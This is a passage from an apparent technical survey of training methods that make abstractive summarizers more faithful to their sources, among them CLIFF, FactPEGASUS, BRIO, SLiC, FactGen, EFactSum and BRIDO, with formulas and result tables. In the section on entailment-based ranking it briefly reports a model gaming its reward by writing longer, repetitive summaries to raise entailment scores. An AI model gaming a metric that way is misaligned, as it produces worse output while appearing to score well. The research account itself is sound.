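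Cao and colleagues also tested the model's rejections on entities that people had labelled in BART's summaries. It rejected 77.6% of the 134 false entities, 25.4% of the 118 that were true but missing from the source, and 13.0% of the 583 that the source supported. Only half of the roughly 210 rejected entities were false. Doubling $\alpha$ reduced the share of true entities rejected from 15% to 6.8%, but also reduced the share of false ones rejected from 77.6% to 68.7%. Like truncation, the method treats difficulty as a sign of error, so it may reject a correct number that the model would have to calculate from the article.

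### Correcting the reference

The FactPEGASUS corrector edits the references before training. It lists the names, dates and numbers in each reference and treats any without an exact match in the source as unsupported. Wan and Bansal tried three ways of dealing with them, here applied to the Arteta reference:

- **Replace** substitutes a shorter form found in the source. "Mikel Arteta" becomes "Arteta", but "Manchester City" stays because the source has nothing to put in its place.
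- **Remove** deletes the unsupported entity and the words that depend on it, such as a preposition. This leaves "Former Arsenal midfielder has taken up a coaching role."
- **Combined** replaces what it can and removes the rest, which gives "Former Arsenal midfielder Arteta has taken up a coaching role."

Unlike masking, the combined version gives the model a complete, supported sentence to imitate. Replacement changed 26% of XSum's training references. Removal changed 75%, which is close to the share of references in which people had found hallucinations.

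Removing unsupported names and numbers can damage a sentence. The corrector removed the subject, an unsupported name, from a sentence about the cyclist Becky James, so the result began "Won her second Olympic silver". In a how-to article on stalkers, "Call 911 if you think you are in danger" became "Call if you think you are in danger". The corrector also misses any unsupported claim that contains no name, date or number.

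### Lowering the probability of wrong outputs

A corrected reference still doesn't tell the model which other outputs are wrong. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a loss that does this, originally to stop models from repeating themselves. For an unwanted token $c$, it adds

$$-\log\left(1 - p(c \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

which is near zero when the token is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the penalty to every token of a reply that contradicts the conversation. Applied to a faulty summary $y^-$, the loss is

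$$\mathcal{L}_{UL} = -\sum_{t} \log\left(1 - p(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\right)$$

This penalizes the correct words of a faulty summary as well as the wrong ones. Suppose a constructed error replaces "Arteta" with "Wenger" after "Former Arsenal midfielder". For those three words, the context is the same in both summaries, but the ordinary loss raises their probability and the unlikelihood loss lowers it. With equal weights, the combined loss on a word with probability $p$ is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.5$, however well the source supports the word. This may be why unlikelihood training sometimes harmed summaries in Cao and Wang's experiments. With one kind of constructed error, it lowered BART's ROUGE-L on XSum from 37.14 to 32.04.

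### CLIFF's contrast between summaries

Cao and Wang's own method, CLIFF, works on the model's internal representation of a whole summary. It averages the vectors from the decoder's last layer over all tokens and passes the result through a small network. For each article, a set $P$ holds faithful summaries (the reference and a paraphrase made by translating it into German and back) and a set $N$ holds faulty ones. If $a$ and $b$ are the two faithful summaries, the contrastive loss is $\ell(a,b) + \ell(b,a)$, with

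$$\ell(a,b) = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(a,b)/\tau}}{\sum_{c \neq a} e^{\mathrm{sim}(a,c)/\tau}}$$

where $c$ runs over all the other summaries in $P$ and $N$, sim is the cosine similarity of two summaries' representations, and $\tau$, the temperature, is 1. Say the two faithful summaries have a similarity of 0.9 and two faulty ones each have a similarity of 0.8 to them. Each of the two terms is then 1.03. If training lowers the similarity of the faulty ones to 0.1, each term falls to 0.64. The total loss adds the contrastive loss to the ordinary one with equal weight. The contrastive part never acts on token probabilities directly, so it affects what the model writes only through the shared network.

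CLIFF makes faulty summaries in four ways. In Cao and Wang's example, the reference describes a short-eared owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" that is now recovering.

- **Entity swap** puts in another name of the same type from the article, so that the owl is found in Bettisfield.
- **Mask-and-fill** hides the name and has BART fill the gap without seeing the article, which gives "a field in South Yorkshire". A variant hides two related phrases and gives an owl found dead in London.
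- **Regeneration** has a summarizer read the article and continue from "found emaciated in". It wrote that the owl was found in Nottinghamshire and was now at a wildlife centre.
- **Low-confidence outputs** are the summarizer's own summaries in which some name or number begins with an improbable token. One describes "an injured golden owl" found in a former coal mine in Lancashire.

The last method is based on an observation about BART's errors. In one summary of a football story, BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the first token of "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne", a first name that was correct but not in the article.

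The table gives QuestEval scores. The mask-and-fill and regeneration rows are for the versions that change names, and "unrelated summaries" means the faulty summaries came from other articles.

| Training | XSum, BART | XSum, PEGASUS | CNN/DailyMail, BART | CNN/DailyMail, PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.09 | 32.50 | 50.94 | 50.21 |
| Unlikelihood, mask-and-fill | 33.21 | 33.04 | 51.01 | 51.11 |
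| CLIFF, unrelated summaries | 33.18 | 32.64 | 50.99 | 51.03 |
| CLIFF, entity swap | 33.30 | 33.09 | 51.05 | 51.16 |
| CLIFF, mask-and-fill | 33.32 | 33.09 | 50.98 | 51.13 |
| CLIFF, regeneration | 33.15 | 33.09 | 51.04 | 50.99 |
| CLIFF, low-confidence outputs | 33.35 | 33.21 | 51.05 | 50.85 |

CLIFF improved on ordinary training in every case, but always by less than one point. When both methods used the same faulty summaries, it beat unlikelihood training in 23 of 28 comparisons. The differences were larger in human evaluation, where three judges compared CLIFF's BART summaries of 100 articles per dataset with those from ordinary training. The table shows the percentage of CLIFF summaries they found more factual and the percentage they found less factual.

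| Training | XSum, more | XSum, less | CNN/DailyMail, more | CNN/DailyMail, less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood, mask-and-fill | 26.3 | 11.7 | 17.3 | 3.0 |
| CLIFF, unrelated summaries | 21.7 | 10.3 | 20.7 | 2.3 |
| CLIFF, low-confidence outputs | 31.3 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 2.3 |

Realistic errors clearly worked better than unrelated summaries on XSum, but no better on CNN/DailyMail, even though a summary of another article is nothing like a mistake the model would make. So on CNN/DailyMail, at least, the gain seems to come from the contrastive loss in general rather than from learning to detect errors.

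### Comparing the summary with its document

CLIFF's loss compares summaries with each other. The FactPEGASUS contrastor compares them with the document, which Wan and Bansal consider closer to the definition of faithfulness:

$$\mathcal{L}_{D,S} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_D, z_S)/\tau)}{\sum_{S' \in N \cup \{S\}} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_D, z_{S'})/\tau)}$$

Here $z_D$ is the average of the encoder's vectors for the document, $z_S$ is the average of the decoder's vectors for the reference, and $N$ is a set of five faulty versions of the reference. For the corrected Arteta reference, an intrinsic error inserts Manuel Pellegrini, whom the article mentions, and an extrinsic error inserts Wenger, whom it does not. The temperature is 0.05, so small differences in similarity affect the loss much more than in CLIFF.

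FactPEGASUS has one more fine-tuning module, the connector, which adds to each article the mask symbol used in the zero-shot test. The table shows how each module affects results on XSum, starting from the model pre-trained on supported sentences. Sentence error is again the percentage of sentences that DAE flags.

| Fine-tuning | ROUGE-L | FactCC | Sentence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.99 | 24.94 | 59.30 |
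| Corrector, replace | 32.48 | 25.06 | 55.05 |
| Corrector, remove | 30.37 | 35.77 | 39.89 |
| Corrector, combined | 31.19 | 33.79 | 38.96 |
| Contrastor, intrinsic errors | 32.14 | 25.26 | 57.61 |
| Contrastor, extrinsic errors | 32.54 | 25.07 | 59.10 |
| Combined corrector and intrinsic contrastor | 31.17 | 34.17 | 38.92 |
| All three modules | 31.17 | 34.32 | 38.66 |

Removing unsupported entities from the references raises the FactCC score by almost 11 points, while the better contrastor raises it by 0.3. Once the references are corrected, the contrastor and connector together add half a point. On WikiHow, by contrast, the corrector alone leaves sentence error unchanged at about 46.9%, but adding the contrastor lowers it to 44.6% and adding the connector lowers it to 42.4%.

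There is little sign that comparing summaries with the document works better than comparing them with each other. When Wan and Bansal applied CLIFF to BART-base, sentence error on XSum fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, a larger drop than either contrastor achieved. However, the starting models and constructed errors also differed, so the larger drop may not be due to the type of comparison.

For the human evaluation, three crowd workers judged each summary of 100 XSum articles. FactPEGASUS had an average factuality score of 39.66 out of 100, compared with 24.67 for BART-base, 29.33 for CLIFF and 31.99 for DAE masking. The lead over DAE masking narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.055$). The cost was 2.6 points of ROUGE-L relative to BART-base (31.17 against 33.78), though some loss is inevitable when a model stops producing unsupported words that the references contain. Workers also rated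 FactPEGASUS slightly less informative, at 58.67 against 61.33, but that difference could be chance. Even with every module, about 60% of the verdicts were still negative. (Part of the gain may come from copying more of the source, although Wan and Bansal found on Gigaword that copying did not explain all of it.)

### Why constructed errors may teach little

If the model would almost never write "Wenger" in the Arteta summary, making the word even less likely has almost no effect on its output. The training signal is also weak, because the unlikelihood penalty on a word with probability 0.001 is only about 0.001. A contrastive loss has a similar weakness, because the model can tell a clumsy swap from the reference without learning to check the source.

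Goyal and Durrett found a large gap between constructed and real errors. Of BART's errors on XSum, 60% brought in material from outside the article, whereas the usual constructed errors mostly swap names within it. Classifiers trained on constructed errors were more than 90% accurate on new errors of the same kind, but only 51% to 54% accurate on real XSum summaries, barely better than chance. Training with 2,000 human-annotated summaries raised accuracy to 78.7%, but that classifier was only 55.9% accurate on CNN/DailyMail, where most errors come from compressing or merging sentences. These results are for classifiers, but a summarizer trained on the same constructed errors probably has the same difficulty.

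Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, tested which constructed errors help a summarizer most. They made 66 versions of each reference, some faithful and some faulty, for hospital records, chemistry papers and biomedical papers. They trained with CLIFF's loss on two faithful and two faulty versions of each reference, and changed the rule for choosing them between runs. The "hard" rule picks the faulty versions to which the model assigns the highest probability and the faithful ones to which it assigns the lowest, and the "easy" rule does the reverse. The table gives the improvement in a combined score from three faithfulness metrics, relative to ordinary fine-tuning, in standard deviations.

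| Rule | Hospital | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| Easy | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| Hard | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |

On average, then, the model learns more from errors it might make itself. But most of that advantage comes from the chemistry results. Hard and easy examples did equally well on hospital records, and random ones did best on biomedical papers. The rule for hard examples also changes the faithful versions, so the faulty ones may not account for all of the gain. In a small check, chemists found 1.90 errors per abstract from the model trained on hard examples, compared with 3.24 with ordinary fine-tuning, but ranked its abstracts slightly lower for relevance.

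CLIFF's low-confidence outputs are the most direct source of realistic errors, since the model has already written them, but nobody has checked that they are wrong. A low probability for a name only suggests an error, and if the name is correct, the contrastive loss pushes the model away from a faithful summary.

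## Fine-tuning by ranking a model's own outputs

Ranking methods have a model generate several outputs for each source, sort them from best to worst with a metric, and train the model to give the better ones higher probability. CLIFF also sorts its training summaries, into faithful and faulty ones, but its loss does not act directly on the model's output probabilities.

After ordinary fine-tuning, a model's probabilities rank its own outputs poorly. For BRIO, Liu and colleagues compared the BART candidate summaries with the highest and lowest ROUGE scores for each CNN/DailyMail article. The better summaries averaged 53.99 ROUGE-1 and the worse ones 33.48, yet BART gave the better one the higher probability only 54.80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Widening BART's beam from 4 to 100 let it consider more candidates but lowered its ROUGE-1 from 44.29 to 42.79.

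### How the ranking loss works

BRIO adds a stage after ordinary fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune the model on the references with the usual maximum likelihood loss.
2. Generate 16 candidates for each training source with diverse beam search, which splits the beam into groups and penalizes the groups for resembling each other.
3. Score the candidates with a metric and sort them from best ($S_1$) to worst ($S_{16}$). BRIO uses ROUGE against the reference.
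4. Continue training with the likelihood loss on the reference plus a weighted ranking loss on the candidates.

The ranking loss, which many papers call a contrastive loss, compares the candidates' length-normalized log-probabilities:

$$f(S) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{|S|} \log p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})}{|S|^{\alpha}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the candidate's token at position $t$. Every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities, so dividing by a power of the length keeps long candidates from losing merely because they are long. The two losses are

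$$\mathcal{L}_{rank} = \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \max\left(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{MLE} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{rank}$$

where $S_i$ is the better candidate of each pair, $\lambda$ is the margin by which it should lead for each step in rank, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the ranking loss.

Suppose three candidates, ranked 1 to 3, have $f$ values of −0.9, −0.7 and −1.4, and the margin is 0.1.

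| Pair | $f$(worse) − $f$(better) + margin × rank gap | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.7 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 and 3 | −1.4 + 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | −1.4 + 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.6 | 0 |

The loss is 0.3, and all of it comes from the first pair, where the model scores the second-best candidate higher than the best. Training raises the probability of candidate 1 relative to candidate 2 until candidate 1 leads by 0.1. Candidate 3 is already far enough behind that it adds nothing to the ranking loss. Quality affects the loss only through the candidates' order, so the loss would still be 0.3 if candidate 1 were barely better than candidate 2, or if all three contained hallucinations.

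FactGen uses the same loss, but Lan and colleagues printed the formula for $f$ with a stray minus sign in front of the logarithm. With that sign, the example's values would be 0.9, 0.7 and 1.4, the loss would be 1.5, and training would make the worst candidate more probable. BRIO's formula has the correct sign, and FactGen's results suggest that its code did too.

The best margin depends on the length exponent $\alpha$. For CNN/DailyMail, BRIO uses $\alpha = 2$ and a margin of 0.001. With that exponent, a 60-token summary with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token has an $f$ of only −30/3600, or about −0.008. For XSum, BRIO uses $\alpha = 0.6$ and a margin of 0.1.

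The weight $\gamma$ is large because the ranking loss is usually small. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 without the ranking loss to 46.01 at a weight of 1 and 47.78 at 100, then fell to 46.83 at 1,000. A model trained with the ranking loss alone could still score summaries written by another model, but Liu and colleagues found that it could no longer write its own, because comparing whole outputs gives little guidance on which token should come next.

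After training, the model gave the better of BART's two summaries the higher probability 79.63% of the time, and widening the beam to 100 now raised ROUGE-1 slightly, to 48.23. Finer distinctions remained difficult, with an average rank correlation between probability and ROUGE of 0.18 across 16 of the model's own candidates, compared with 0.05 for BART.

Ranking can also remove unwanted patterns that a model learns in ordinary training. In the CNN/DailyMail test set, 331 of the 11,490 references contain the phrase "click here", left over from links on the web page. BART wrote it in 96 summaries and BRIO in none. Liu and colleagues think this is because candidates with the phrase rarely scored well, as most references lack it. Ranking can still reward an unsupported name, because a candidate gains ROUGE points if the name matches the reference.

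### Variations on the loss

*Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) introduced a similar method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). It also ranks candidates by similarity to the reference, but measures similarity with the model's own decoder vectors, averaged over matching spans of one to eight tokens. On four summarization datasets, ranking by this measure worked about as well as ranking by ROUGE.

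They compared four losses. The simplest takes one random pair, with $y_+$ the better candidate and $y_-$ the worse, and requires a fixed lead of $\beta$:

$$\max\left(0,\; \beta - \log P(y_+ \mid x) + \log P(y_- \mid x)\right)$$

The table gives each loss's average improvement in ROUGE over ordinary fine-tuning.

| Loss | How it works | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The better candidate must lead by a fixed margin | 4.27% |
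| Margin | The required lead grows with the difference in similarity | 3.63% |
| List-wise rank | BRIO's loss, over a whole list of candidates | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | Raises the average similarity of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities | 3.47% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than how far apart they are. But the four losses gave similar results, and all clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning.

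SLiC also has a regularizer, a second loss that keeps the model close to its starting point. One option is the likelihood loss on the reference, as in BRIO. The other is the KL divergence between the token probabilities of the new model and those of the fine-tuned model, which penalizes the new model for changing its predictions along the reference. The two gave similar improvements (4.06% and 4.09%). Without any regularizer, the improvement was 3.48%, about 85% as large. This is hard to reconcile with the result from BRIO, where removing the likelihood loss left the model unable to generate text. The two methods differ in their ranking losses and training settings, so one may have changed the model much more than the other.

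Diverse beam search was unnecessary. Candidates from ordinary beam search improved results by 3.70%, compared with 3.26% for diverse beam search and 3.51% for random sampling from the most probable tokens. The benefit lasted as models grew from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, although it was uneven for the largest model, whose ROUGE-1 rose from 44.31 to 47.97 on CNN/DailyMail but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on XSum.

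### Why the choice of metric matters

All these gains are measured in ROUGE, and training a model to rank candidates by similarity to the reference encourages it to reproduce the reference's hallucinations. For instance, the Arteta reference says that he took a job at Manchester City, which the article never mentions. A candidate summary that names the club would tend to outrank one that ends with his retirement.

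Dixit, Wang and Chen (2023) measured the effect in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*. On CNN/DailyMail, BRIO's FactCC score was 30.35, below BART's 49.07, and its DAE error rate was nearly twice BART's (0.093 against 0.049). On XSum, where BRIO starts from PEGASUS, its FactCC score was 21.47, down from PEGASUS's 24.33.

*BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) found the same pattern with QAFactEval, a question-based metric. On its main score, out of 5, BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries got 4.55, BRIO's 4.07 and the references 3.46, so BRIO had again moved toward its references. Part of the drop may come from BRIO copying less, because question-based metrics tend to favor copied text. About 24% of the word pairs in BRIO's summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 9% for BART. In the same paper, GPT-4 rated BRIO slightly higher than BART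 for consistency.

One remedy is to change the metric that ranks the candidates. *Calibrating Likelihoods towards Consistency in Summarization Models* (Zablotskaia, Khalman et al., 2023) keeps SLiC's pairwise loss and KL regularizer but ranks candidates by the probability that the source entails them. The entailment model has 11 billion parameters and would be slow to use in reinforcement learning, but here the summarization model generates its candidates once and the entailment model scores each of them once.

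In one example, an article reports that a woman survived a cheetah attack at a South African game park by playing dead. A summarizer trained to match references wrote that the cheetah had mauled her to death and that she had won a six-figure sum. After training with entailment scores, the summarizer wrote that she had suffered injuries and had "played dead".

The model also found a way to exploit the scores. Longer summaries tended to have slightly higher entailment probabilities, and some runs produced summaries that repeated the same sentences over and over. Zablotskaia and colleagues therefore multiplied each candidate's log-probability in the loss by a length factor:

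$$f_{len}(y) = 1 - \left|1 - \frac{\ell(y)}{\ell(\bar{y})}\right|$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the candidate's length and $\ell(\bar{y})$ the reference's. The factor is 1 for a candidate as long as the reference, 0.5 for one that is half as long again, and 0 for one twice as long. An overlong winner thus gets a weaker push, or none. Past double the length the factor becomes negative, so training lowers the probability of an overlong winner, as intended. But by the same formula it raises the probability of an overlong loser, which is presumably an oversight and harmless only if such candidates are rare.

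The new summaries were more consistent with their sources in both human and automatic evaluations. However, the method requires candidates that differ in faithfulness. Entailment scores varied widely on four of the five datasets, but on CNN/DailyMail most candidates for the same article had similar scores, so there was little basis for ranking them.

### FactGen's results on three tasks

FactGen combines BRIO's loss with the pre-training on entailed sentences. Like BRIO, it generates 16 candidates per source and gives the ranking loss a weight of 100. It ranks summaries and dialogue replies by FactCC and descriptions of tables by PARENT. The table compares its summaries with those of other models that Lan and colleagues tested.

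| Model | XSum FactCC | XSum QuestEval | XSum SummaC | CNN/DM FactCC | CNN/DM QuestEval | CNN/DM SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 22.54 | 45.86 | 37.23 | 72.95 | 50.69 | 78.86 |
| Loss truncation | 23.65 | 45.93 | 37.88 | 73.00 | 50.65 | 78.85 |
| Unlikelihood | 23.88 | 46.09 | 37.21 | 75.31 | 50.45 | 81.95 |
| CLIFF | 23.51 | 45.45 | 40.29 | 75.66 | 50.47 | 84.24 |
| FactGen | 37.42 | 45.63 | 40.25 | 89.86 | 51.14 | 85.68 |

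ROUGE-1 barely changed from BART's, going from 45.10 to 45.03 on XSum and from 44.30 to 44.73 on CNN/DailyMail. FactGen has by far the best FactCC scores, which it was trained to improve. The XSum results are less impressive on the two metrics not used in fine-tuning. SummaC rose by three points, no more than with CLIFF, and QuestEval fell by 0.23. FactCC rose the most, but it was the least informative metric about XSum errors in Cao and Wang's comparison with human annotations. The CNN/DailyMail results are more convincing because all three metrics improved.

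The human evaluation does favor FactGen. Two graduate students with a background in linguistics compared 100 outputs per dataset with BART's outputs for the same sources. WikiPerson, the table-to-text dataset, pairs facts about a person with a short biography. The table gives the percentage of judgments in which each model was more or less factual than BART; the rest were ties.

| Model | XSum, more | XSum, less | WikiPerson, more | WikiPerson, less |
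|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 20.0 | 19.5 | – | – |
| Loss truncation | 16.0 | 14.5 | 26.5 | 20.0 |
| CLIFF | 24.5 | 17.0 | – | – |
| Aug-plan | – | – | 24.5 | 43.0 |
| FactGen | 28.5 | 12.0 | 39.5 | 14.0 |

On XSum, student raters found FactGen's summary more factual than BART's in 28.5% of cases and less factual in 12.0%. They rated the two about equally informative (18.5% against 18.0%). The students knew which output was BART's, which could have biased them against it, but this would have helped the other models as much as FactGen. FactGen's lead over CLIFF is therefore fairly trustworthy, though modest. Its net gain over BART, about one summary in six, is much smaller than the 66% rise in FactCC suggests.

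Some of FactGen's outputs still contain errors. One article reports that police found a man's body on a road in Alfreton and wanted to hear from anyone who had noticed damage to a car. BART's output placed the body at a house in Nottinghamshire. FactGen's output, "The body of a man has been found in a car in a road," omits the invented house and county but puts the body in a car, which the article does not report.

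The table-to-text results are stronger. FactGen raised PARENT on WikiPerson from 53.06 to 56.72, and the judges preferred it to BART by 39.5% to 14.0%. BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference, fell from 31.93 to 29.97, but some loss was likely because WikiPerson references contain unsupported details. Given a table about the scholar Walter William Skeat, BART invented a merchant father and a professorship. FactGen left these out and mostly listed the dates, places and schools in the table, but it called him a "classical scholar" although the table gives no occupation.

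A PARENT score alone can be a poor guide to factual accuracy. Aug-plan, a rival system, scored 56.75, the same as FactGen, but people judged it less factual than BART far more often than they judged it more factual. Its biography of Skeat includes the nonsensical phrase "place of London country of Cambridge", which is made from words in the table. PARENT gives credit for such words wherever they appear.

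For dialogue, Lan and colleagues gave the model 31 possible replies to a conversation, instead of having it write one, and recorded which reply it assigned the highest probability. One was the actual reply from the dataset, ten were consistent with the speaker's persona, ten contradicted it, and ten were random. The last column of the table is the remainder.

| Model | Consistent | Contradictory | Actual reply | Random |
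|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing blindly | 32.3 | 32.3 | 3.2 | 32.3 |
| BART | 30.8 | 40.4 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| Loss truncation | 32.5 | 37.3 | 18.5 | 11.8 |
| FactGen | 37.3 | 30.6 | 14.2 | 17.9 |

BART chose a contradictory reply more often than chance, probably because such replies are on topic and differ from a good one by only a word or two. FactGen reduced the rate from 40.4% to 30.6%, but nearly half of the replies it chose instead were random ones, so it avoided contradictory replies partly by choosing less relevant ones. The test also measures ranking, which is what the new loss trains, so it may overstate any improvement in the replies the model would write.

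### What each stage of FactGen contributes

Lan and colleagues also tested the two stages separately on XSum. The table shows the change from BART.

| Stages | ROUGE-1 | FactCC | QuestEval | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special pre-training only | +0.42 | +0.48 | +0.42 | +0.53 |
| Ranking only | −1.75 | +18.42 | −1.47 | +1.96 |
| Both | −0.07 | +14.88 | −0.23 | +3.02 |

Ranking accounts for nearly all of the rise in FactCC. Without the special pre-training, it raises FactCC to 40.96, but it also lowers ROUGE-1 to 43.35 and QuestEval by 1.47 points. Pre-training alone brings only small gains, but it helps more when combined with ranking. If the two effects added up, the full model would lose 1.33 points of ROUGE-1 and 1.05 of QuestEval, but it lost only 0.07 and 0.23.

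This fits the idea that pre-training mainly keeps the model from fitting FactCC too closely. A lower weight on the ranking loss might have the same effect with less compute. In a separate test, Lan and colleagues found that raising the weight made outputs more faithful and slightly less informative, until further increases made no difference. They did not try a lower weight without the special pre-training. Human judges rated only the full model, so it is unknown whether its summaries are really better than those from ranking alone.

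### Ranking by two metrics at once

Dixit and colleagues tried to keep the ranking loss from trading one kind of quality for another. Their method, EFactSum, uses both FactCC and ROUGE to choose candidates:

1. Generate six candidates per article, some with an ordinary fine-tuned model and some with CLIFF, to make sure that there are enough faithful ones.
2. Split them into those that FactCC accepts and those it rejects. Skip articles without at least two of each.
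3. Keep the accepted candidates with the highest ROUGE scores and an equal number of rejected candidates with the lowest.
4. Train with BRIO's loss to rank the candidates by factuality.

The ROUGE step makes it more likely, but not certain, that the more faithful summary in a pair also has the higher ROUGE score. The table's DAE column gives an error rate, so lower is better. "Ordinary" refers to PEGASUS for XSum and BART for CNN/DailyMail.

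| Model | XSum ROUGE-1 | XSum FactCC | XSum DAE | CNN/DM ROUGE-1 | CNN/DM FactCC | CNN/DM DAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.07 | 24.33 | 0.426 | 43.04 | 49.07 | 0.049 |
| BRIO | 48.69 | 21.47 | 0.452 | 47.53 | 30.35 | 0.093 |
| CLIFF | 46.33 | 24.54 | 0.386 | 44.14 | 51.84 | 0.047 |
| EFactSum | 47.24 | 30.48 | 0.417 | 44.37 | 60.74 | 0.041 |

EFactSum improved every score in the table over ordinary training. Its FactCC gain on XSum is less than half of FactGen's, but the two gains are hard to compare because the papers evidently computed FactCC differently (BART scores 49.07 on CNN/DailyMail in EFactSum's tests and 72.95 in FactGen's). On DAE, which the training did not use, the XSum error rate fell only from 0.426 to 0.417, and CLIFF did better.

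Keeping the two groups of candidates equal in size and using ROUGE to choose within them both helped. When Dixit and colleagues ranked all the candidates by FactCC without balancing the groups, the FactCC score on XSum reached only 26.38. When they balanced the groups but chose within them by FactCC instead of ROUGE, the FactCC score reached 29.83, but ROUGE-L fell from 39.45 to 38.34. Training took three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, plus the time to generate and score the candidates.

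The EFactSum paper includes no human evaluation of the summaries, and one of its examples suggests that a model can score well by being less specific. PEGASUS wrote that Goldman Sachs would no longer interview students face to face for analyst jobs, although the bank was keeping its second-round interviews in person. EFactSum's summary, "Goldman Sachs is changing the way it hires students," is faithful but gives the reader very little information.

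*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) generates pairs of similar summaries and uses several weak faithfulness metrics to choose the better one. It discards pairs on which the metrics strongly disagree. The method needs no reference summaries, and because the two summaries in a pair differ by only a few words, the model should learn which words affect faithfulness.

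### Ranking by agreement among candidates

BRIDO dispenses with faithfulness metrics. Lee and colleagues assume that candidates disagree more about invented details than about details in the source, because a source supports one answer while a guess could be almost anything. They therefore score each of $N$ candidates by its average ROUGE overlap with the others:

$$\mathrm{score}(S_i) = \frac{1}{N-1+w}\left(\sum_{j \neq i} R(S_i, S_j) + w\,R(S_i, S^*)\right)$$

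where $R$ is ROUGE, $S^*$ is the reference and $w$ is the weight of the reference. At $w = 0$ the reference has no influence, and as $w$ grows the ranking approaches BRIO's.

Suppose the three candidates for the article about Lampard's goals are "Lampard outscored Carrick", "Lampard beat Carrick" and "Gerrard outscored Carrick", and $w$ is 0. The first shares two of its three words with each of the others, so it scores 0.67. The other two share two words with the first and one with each other, so both score 0.50. The hallucination, "Gerrard outscored Carrick", scores below the best candidate but ties with a faithful summary that uses a less common verb. Ranking by agreement also can't detect an error that most candidates share. For the Manchester cancer centre, all six of BART's candidates included a sum of money that the article did not give.

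The table gives the results with 32 candidates. QAFactEval scores are out of 5. G-Eval is GPT-4's consistency rating, from 1 to 5. The last row uses BRIDO's other settings but ranks candidates by the reference alone, as BRIO does.

| Training | XSum QAFactEval | XSum G-Eval | CNN/DM QAFactEval | CNN/DM G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 3.62 | 4.55 | 4.42 |
| BRIO | 1.96 | 3.68 | 4.07 | 4.45 |
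| BRIDO, candidates only | 2.01 | 3.89 | 4.42 | 4.58 |
| BRIDO, half the weight on the reference | 2.01 | 3.91 | 4.22 | 4.62 |
| Reference only, BRIDO's settings | 2.01 | 3.77 | 4.21 | 4.52 |

Lee and colleagues report that BRIDO improves consistency over BRIO by 6.25% on XSum and 3.82% on CNN/DailyMail. These figures come from the version that gives the reference half the weight, which they selected based on its G-Eval scores. A version that ignores agreement among the candidates still achieves around 40% of the improvement, so that share must come from other settings, such as the number of candidates and the margin.

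QAFactEval, by contrast, shows no difference on XSum between ranking by agreement and ranking by the reference, and on CNN/DailyMail it scores every version of BRIDO below plain BART. Lee and colleagues trust G-Eval more, because QAFactEval favors copied text and BART copies a lot. That is a fair point, but G-Eval is also questionable, because it rated the XSum references more consistent than PEGASUS's summaries (3.70 against 3.62), although the references often contain unsupported details. There is no way to tell which metric is right without a human evaluation, which Lee and colleagues leave to future work.

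*Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) gives some newer support for using agreement, but applies it during generation instead of training, choosing the candidate that best matches the others. In one setting, this raised the score on FIZZ, a faithfulness metric, from 16.91 to 27.79 on XSum and from 39.36 to 52.44 on CNN/DailyMail. That setting also appears to use a second faithfulness metric, FENICE, so agreement alone may not explain the gain.

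### Which candidates teach the most

The methods so far differ in how they score candidates, but which candidates they rank also matters, especially for long documents, where only a few fit in a processor's memory. Adams and colleagues studied this choice with the same hospital, chemistry and biomedical texts they used to test constructed errors. For each source, they generated 20 candidates with two summarization models, selected four by one of 14 rules, and trained with BRIO's loss. They ranked the four by relevance, a combination of ROUGE and BERTScore (which compares words by their vectors), both measured against the reference.

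The table gives the average change, in standard deviations, over ordinary fine-tuning for the most informative rules. Faithfulness combines three metrics that compare the output with the source.

| Candidates selected | Relevance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.110 | 0.068 |
| Highest in the beam | 0.128 | 0.031 |
| Lowest in the beam | 0.062 | 0.069 |
| Widest gaps in relevance | 0.110 | 0.077 |
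| Narrowest gaps in relevance | 0.067 | −0.007 |
| Longest | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Shortest | 0.085 | 0.106 |

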